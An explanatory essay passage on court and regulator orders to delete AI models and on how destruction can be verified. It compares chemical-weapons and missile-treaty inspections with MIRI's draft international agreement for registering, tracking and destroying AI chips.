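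In the example, a company that gets caught loses 20 times what it gained. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, objects to this disproportion. Orders usually require a company to delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule applies regardless of how much the data contributed to the model, whether the company knew it was unlawful, or what the model is worth to people who did nothing wrong. Courts normally require disgorgement to match the wrongdoer's gains and be causally linked to the wrong.

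He accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases so far. He is more worried about private lawsuits over very large models. A plaintiff with a modest claim could threaten to destroy a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far above what the claim is worth. When he published the article in 2025, no court had ruled on the remedy, and no statute specifically provided for it. He wants judges to use the tests they already apply to injunctions, such as how culpable the defendant was, whom deletion would harm, and whether a milder remedy would work.

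Lee divides deletion orders into two kinds according to when the harm occurs. When a company does wrong while making a model, for instance by collecting data unlawfully, deletion is meant to stop it profiting. When the harm comes from using a model, whatever the source of its data, deletion works more like a product recall. A judge in the first kind of case would ask how the company got the data, and in the second, how dangerous the model is and whether anything short of deletion would make it safe.

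The FTC's order against Rite Aid shows how a remedy can fail to match the harm. The FTC complained about Rite Aid's use of a supplier's face recognition system, but the order covered models derived from data that Rite Aid collected or used with that system. Lee points out that these may not include the model that did the harm, in which case the supplier could keep selling it to other shops.

Lee also warns that many companies may contribute to one AI system, and one model may be part of many systems. Deleting a model can hurt businesses that merely built on it while barely affecting the company at fault. This seems the more practical of the two objections for a widely used model, because a hospital or bank that depends on it may need months to replace it.

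The proportionality argument is strong when a few of the billions of documents used to train a huge model turn out to be unlawful, but weak in a case like Everalbum's, where a company allegedly misled its customers about their photos and built a product from them. Judges can use Wilf-Townsend's proposed tests to distinguish these cases.

But neither side of this dispute deals much with cheating. A company ordered to delete a $100 million model can keep nearly all of that value by hiding one drive with a copy on it. Harsher remedies increase the temptation to cheat, so an agency that wants to order the deletion of valuable models needs far better checks than Everalbum received, or the penalty will fall only on companies that obey.

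### Infringing copies and the Bartz settlement

American copyright law gives courts a much older power to order destruction. While a lawsuit is under way, a court may impound copies that the plaintiff says are infringing. In its final judgment, it may order the destruction of infringing copies and of the plates, moulds and other articles that someone could use to reproduce them. Congress wrote this law with printing presses and film negatives in mind. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it asked the court to use this power to destroy every GPT model that incorporated its articles.

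Whether a court can order a model destroyed for copyright infringement depends partly on whether the weights contain copies of the works. Two European courts, applying their own countries' laws, took different views within a week of each other in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain reproductions of song lyrics, which they could output almost word for word. The Munich court's view makes an order to destroy a model easier to defend, although a judge could still choose a milder remedy, such as a filter that blocks the lyrics.

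The largest American copyright settlement did not require the developer to delete its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading books from pirate websites. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training models on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The court gave its final approval in July 2026.

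The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies made from them. It did not require the company to delete any model, because the judge had found fault with the company's library of pirated files but not with the training.

Bartz is therefore weak evidence on whether courts will order companies to destroy models. But it shows that a payment for each work can compensate authors without destroying anything, the kind of alternative Wilf-Townsend recommends. Destroying Anthropic's files has little effect on the supply of pirated books, because the same books are still available on pirate websites.

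### When the law forbids deletion

A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, which can include a model. An expert may need to run the model to check whether it repeats a plaintiff's book or misidentifies people of one race. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or may decide the case against it. A company that obeys an FTC deletion order could therefore be penalised in a separate lawsuit.

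The Everalbum order handles this conflict with an exception. The company could keep anything that another law or court required it to preserve, but it had to describe the material to the FTC in detail and identify the legal duty. Once the duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the forbidden model in the company's hands, possibly for years, and a new lawsuit can restart the wait. In Bartz, too, Anthropic's duty to destroy the pirated files was subject to its duties to preserve evidence.

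A court's preservation order can also override deletions that no regulator ordered. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to keep records of ChatGPT's answers that it would otherwise have erased, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The duty to keep new records ended that September, but for several months the company could not lawfully delete records as it had told its customers it would.

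A neutral custodian could resolve most of these conflicts by holding one encrypted copy of the model, as an evidence store would hold seized weights. The company would delete its own copies on schedule and would not have the decryption key. The custodian would destroy its copy when the last case ended. If a court needs to know only which data went into the model, the training records may be enough. The judge should ask for a copy of the model only if someone can explain what test it would be used for.

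### Withdrawal in the European Union

European authorities have broader written powers than the FTC, though some of these powers don't extend to destroying a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing a model keeps it from new customers and recalling it is meant to end its use by existing ones, but neither requires the provider to erase its own weights.

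National product safety authorities can go further. The EU's general market surveillance rules allow them to require a business to destroy a dangerous product or make it inoperable, and the AI Act extends those rules to AI systems. An inspector can watch toys or heaters being crushed, but would face the same difficulty as the FTC in confirming that software on a provider's servers had been destroyed.

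Data protection law comes closest to the American orders. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advised that a regulator may order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed personal data. The regulator should consider whether the order is proportionate and first ask whether erasing part of the dataset would be enough. This answers much of Wilf-Townsend's objection, since it makes deleting the whole model a last resort. The advice does not explain how a regulator would confirm that a developer with data centres on several continents had erased every copy.

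## Destruction under inspection, from weapons treaties to AI proposals

Arms inspectors have confirmed destruction much more successfully than regulators who order companies to delete models. Since 1988 they have watched states destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and about 2,700 missiles. Their methods suit AI chips fairly well, because a witness can count them, identify them and watch a machine crush them, but suit model weights badly. Even with missiles and nerve gas, states have sometimes destroyed everything they declared but left other weapons undeclared.

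### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member state to declare and destroy its chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction. On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes.

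Eight countries had declared stocks of chemical weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States owned nearly all of them, with Russia declaring roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

Each country lists its weapons by type, quantity and location. Inspectors visit the storage sites, compare the contents with the list and can seal what they have counted. Once a destruction plant starts operating, inspectors stay on site, check the weapons going in and monitor the process through cameras and instruments. The OPCW planned to keep monitoring the final two American plants after the last rocket was destroyed, while workers closed the plants and disposed of the waste.

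Inspected destruction is much stronger evidence than a certificate from the owner's own staff. The inspectors don't work for the owner, and they follow the weapons from the first count until they are destroyed, so there is no unwatched weekend like the one Yates used in Martinsburg. But the United States had ten years to destroy its chemical weapons and took 26, partly because nerve agents are dangerous to handle. Chips are not, so a government should need far less time to destroy them.

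### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States declared 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, and the two countries named 12 sites for destroying them, according to FAS's *INF Elimination Inspections*. By the end of May 1991, they had destroyed 7,771 missiles, launchers and other pieces of equipment, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service.

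Neither side could destroy a missile unless the other side's inspectors were there. The owner gave 30 days' notice of the place and date. The inspectors gave 72 hours' notice before arriving in the country, then stayed until the work was done. American teams made 129 such trips to the Soviet Union and, as FAS reports, observed every elimination.

Inspectors also checked that they were watching the right missile. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, described an early visit where the missile was in its canister with both ends open. His inspectors took measurements until they were satisfied that it was an SS-20, the main Soviet type. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and launched some. American crews burned their Pershing missiles.

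This did not destroy the nuclear warheads in either country. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles* reports that crews removed and stored the warheads and guidance systems before the first Pershings were burned. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range weapons, also let governments keep the warheads they removed. Missiles and launchers are big enough to count, whereas a warhead is easier to hide and its design is secret. Proposals to control AI through chips rather than models rest on much the same reasoning and have the same weakness, because the model may still exist after the server is destroyed.

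START had detailed rules on destruction. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* explains that, for missiles with mobile launchers, inspectors first read a unique identifier and took measurements. If they still couldn't tell which type of missile was in the canister, the owner had to help, if necessary by cutting a viewing hole. The owner then had to burn, blow up, crush or cut in two the parts listed in the rules, but could salvage everything else.

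The rule for destroying road-mobile launchers shows why such lists matter. Workers had to shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres and were banned from reattaching the piece. Negotiators added that ban because the Soviets had welded parts back onto SS-23 launchers after cutting them up under the INF Treaty. Workshops that move processors from dead boards to new ones would find similar gaps in a carelessly written rule on AI chips.

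Under START, satellites rather than inspectors verified the destruction of missile silos. The owner dug out the silo to a depth of at least eight metres, or blew it up to a depth of at least six, and left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it. A similar method wouldn't work for chips, because anyone can destroy a chip, or pretend to, indoors where satellites can't see.

A weapon also counted against its owner under START until the owner had finished the destruction procedure. In July 2001 Ukraine still had 130 warheads counted against it, although all its warheads had gone to Russia, because it had not yet destroyed the 13 missiles that once carried them, according to a note in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) shows that by December of that year the United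 States and Russia were each below the limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads.

After each elimination, the leader of the inspection team signed a report on what the team had measured and seen. Officials at home later used the report, along with whatever else they knew, to judge whether the other side had complied with the treaty. A destruction certificate for AI chips should likewise be read as a record of what inspectors observed, not as a finding of compliance.

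### When the list is incomplete

The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed all of them in front of American inspectors. About two years before it signed the treaty, it had moved another 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, 24 to each. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) reports that the United States learned of the transfers only that year. The transferred missiles were 23% of the 311 now known, and the inspections at the elimination sites could not have revealed any of them.

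American intelligence had little basis for questioning the Soviet figure. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, noted that a 1988 Pentagon publication had put the number of missiles at "over 75", so a declaration of 200 did not look too low. The Soviet Union added the other 39 when the treaty took effect. Hyde, a Republican congressman, was arguing that the Soviets had acted in bad faith, but the figures support his narrower complaint that American intelligence was poor.

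The transfers may have been legal, because the treaty covered only American and Soviet weapons and so might not have applied to missiles that already belonged to another country (Los Angeles Times, 1990). An agreement on AI chips would have the same gap if a government could give its chips to a friendly country that had not joined. Seven years after the discovery, Bulgaria and Slovakia were still refusing to destroy the last few missiles, citing cost, the environment and national security.

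In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons and destroy them under supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of them, leaving few usable records. In 1992 it admitted having destroyed missiles and chemical weapons this way, and in 1995 it admitted the same for biological weapons. By then inspectors had good reason to distrust its claims.

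UN inspectors accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that the Soviet Union had sold Iraq, by comparing the sales figure with Iraqi records and recovered wreckage. Anthrax was harder because Iraq had made it at home, so no supplier could say how much there had been. In early 2003 Iraq offered to have scientists analyse the soil where it said it had poured the anthrax away. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that even a measured quantity would be open to interpretation. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had indeed destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

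A state can destroy its weapons and be unable to prove it. A company that deletes a model before a regulator can inspect the process has a similar problem, though the consequences are much smaller. Paravision reportedly deleted its models before the FTC's order took effect, and it could offer little evidence beyond its own statement.

Syria was one of the eight countries in the OPCW's total. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that all of them had been destroyed. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. For years the OPCW's experts reported that they could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the organisation said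 that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

The OPCW's announcement in July 2023 was accurate and carefully worded, saying that all *declared* chemical weapons stockpiles had been destroyed. An inspector who watches a furnace can confirm what goes into it. To judge whether the owner held something back, which arms controllers call the completeness problem, she needs other evidence, such as supplier records, defectors, satellite pictures or surprise visits.

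Iraq's missiles were easier to check in this way than its anthrax. AI chips resemble the missiles, because a few manufacturers make nearly all the advanced ones and know how many they sold. Weights are more like the anthrax, because anyone with one copy can make more, but they are even harder to check, because copying them costs almost nothing and uses no raw materials that an inspector could trace.

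### A draft agreement for AI chips

The most detailed proposal for supervised destruction of AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Destruction is a small part of the treaty, which would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, monitors smaller ones and tracks AI chips.

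Article V applies to any connected or co-located group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers would not be covered because they come to exactly 16, but three in one building would be. A single eight-chip B200 server would count as about 18 H100s, so it would have to be registered. Governments may not split up a larger group to get below the limit.

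The article sets out a sequence of duties that resembles the older treaties:

1. Within 120 days, each government gathers its covered chips into declared facilities and gives the coalition's technical body a register of them. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The government updates it at least every 90 days.
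2. A government that wants to move chips gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch the move, and the technical body may ask for chain-of-custody records.
3. Nobody destroys chips without oversight. The technical body approves the method, and the government submits a destruction certificate.
4. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body has arranged certification of its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell parts from it without permission.

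The last rule has the same effect as START's treatment of Ukraine's missiles. It removes the easiest excuse for a missing chip, that it failed and someone threw it away. It also gives owners a reason to keep and report broken hardware, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy such chips at a reduced price. The ban on unsupervised destruction would prevent a repeat of Iraq's difficulty if governments obeyed it.

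Scher and colleagues also considered destroying working chips. A country that decided to break the agreement would have to rebuild its factories and data centres first, which might take a decade or more. They rejected this because they think monitoring is feasible and existing AI services are valuable. Under their proposal, if inspectors can't confirm what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

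### The missing annex and the released models

Article V leaves the details of destruction to an annex that does not exist yet. The annex would have to specify which parts of a chip to break, how small the pieces must be, how a witness identifies each chip and who keeps the evidence. START specified such details down to the centimetre. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft warns that its authors are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are guesses.

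START offers two ideas for the annex. It had a procedure for weapons lost or damaged beyond repair in an accident, whereas Article V has no rule for a chip that burns in a fire or can't be found. Such a chip could stay on the register for ever, or an official could quietly cross it off. START also required a joint commission to agree procedures for unusual missiles before anyone could eliminate them under the treaty. New chips appear every year or two, so a standing committee seems better suited to them than a fixed list.

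The annex would also need to plan for large numbers of chips. At two minutes per chip, the drilling rate assumed earlier, one drill running day and night would take almost four years to process one million chips. Twenty drills could do it in about ten weeks. A few large elimination sites, like the 12 under the INF Treaty, would make better use of inspectors than hundreds of small ones, but would put more truckloads of chips on the road.

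The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a run. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. The developers of many existing models have released the weights openly, and Scher and colleagues accept that it is "not feasible" to stop people using them. They propose instead to limit how much people can improve them, by banning further training of an older model beyond 10²³ FLOP.

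That limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, or two servers, could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, someone with a downloaded model could reach 10²³ FLOP and break the rule in 73 days. No inspector would be watching, because 16 H100s fall just within the exemption.

The concession also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, and that governments would need more invasive controls if that changed. Governments that wait longer would have to leave more capable models in circulation.

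The draft could even increase the number of copies, because the technical body may ask a developer for copies of a model at various stages of a monitored training run, including the finished model. The body would then need the same divided keys, offline machines and independent logs as an evidence store, but the draft requires only "robust security practices".

### Finding hidden chips

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to declare everything voluntarily. They would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections. How well this works depends mainly on the size of the group of chips:

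| H100s in one group | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the authors expect officials to have registered such groups | Use of satellite images in international checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not listed as useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not listed as useful |

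These dates don't fit well with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to locate and gather every covered group. The dates in the table seem more realistic, but a register that takes two years to complete would leave a long period when nobody could tell a late declaration from a dishonest one.

Suppose manufacturers' records show that a country received 100,000 H100s. Its register lists 92,000, and destruction certificates cover 5,000 more:

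100,000 − 92,000 − 5,000 = 3,000

Officials have accounted for 97% of the chips. Some of the remaining 3,000 may be in small exempt groups or in another country, but if someone has put them all in one building, that person can reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject the argument that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones and make them unimportant. They think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

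Smuggling makes it harder to account for chips, because the manufacturer's records list the wrong country. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 chips, split into groups of 16, would fill 6,250 sites. A determined government could hide some of these sites, although chips scattered this way would be much less useful for training a large model.

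The draft lets a country request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That should be enough to stop a truckload of servers from leaving, but an engineer could wipe or copy a model in far less than 24 hours. The draft also allows only 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

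A more serious weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. In the earlier version of the text, a majority of a 15-member council could approve one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Requiring unanimity may make the agreement easier for the two powers to sign, but it weakens the check on the two countries with the most to hide. Scher and colleagues rely on each power's intelligence services to make up for this.

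Earlier studies also concentrated on finding and monitoring chips rather than destroying them. In 2023 Mauricio Baker used the history of nuclear arms control to argue that the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could become manageable if governments prepared early. He wanted them to develop affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and to build an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways to detect forbidden training and undeclared data centres. The ten methods range from energy monitoring and customs data to inspections of chip factories, and none concerns destruction.

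Scher and colleagues draw on two later reports for tracking and monitoring chips: Scher and Thiergart's study of verification mechanisms and a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than Baker or Wasil by making the register and the destruction certificate parts of one system. A certificate means much more when it removes a particular serial number from a list that someone else has checked.

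### Objections and replies

Governments and companies may refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility. It also requires both the inspected country and the country that asked for a challenge inspection to approve the team, and it allows fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at military or intelligence sites. These compromises are sensible and resemble those in older treaties, but a government that wanted to hide chips would probably put them at a military site, where inspections could be lighter.

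Destruction raises fewer secrecy problems than monitoring. An inspector who watches a machine shred a chip doesn't need to know what the chip was computing, and the owner can remove the drives first. Secrecy is also less of a problem with chips than with warheads, because a chip is a commercial product that anyone with enough money could have bought and examined.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets. To limit the harm, they would let large data centres stay where they are, in private hands, and let owners of smaller groups of chips use them remotely after the chips are moved. They note that the US government could take chips for public use if it paid fair compensation. At their price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 100,000 chips from small owners would cost about $3 billion. That is a large sum for an inspectorate but only about 4% of Nvidia's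 data-centre revenue for one quarter of early 2026. The AI progress that the agreement would prevent is a bigger loss, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

The most common objection is that no government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, replies that political will is often missing until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly creates it. Some treaties did come about that way, but for many other proposals the crisis never came or led to something else.

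MIRI also describes a gradual route. The two countries would begin by tracking chips at home and promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. In the next stage, they would negotiate limits on training and test inspection methods together.

The rules on destruction need even less agreement than that. A customs service or prosecutor's office could adopt them for the chips it seizes, including the rule on broken chips. Officials who did this for a few hundred chips would also learn what the missing annex should contain.
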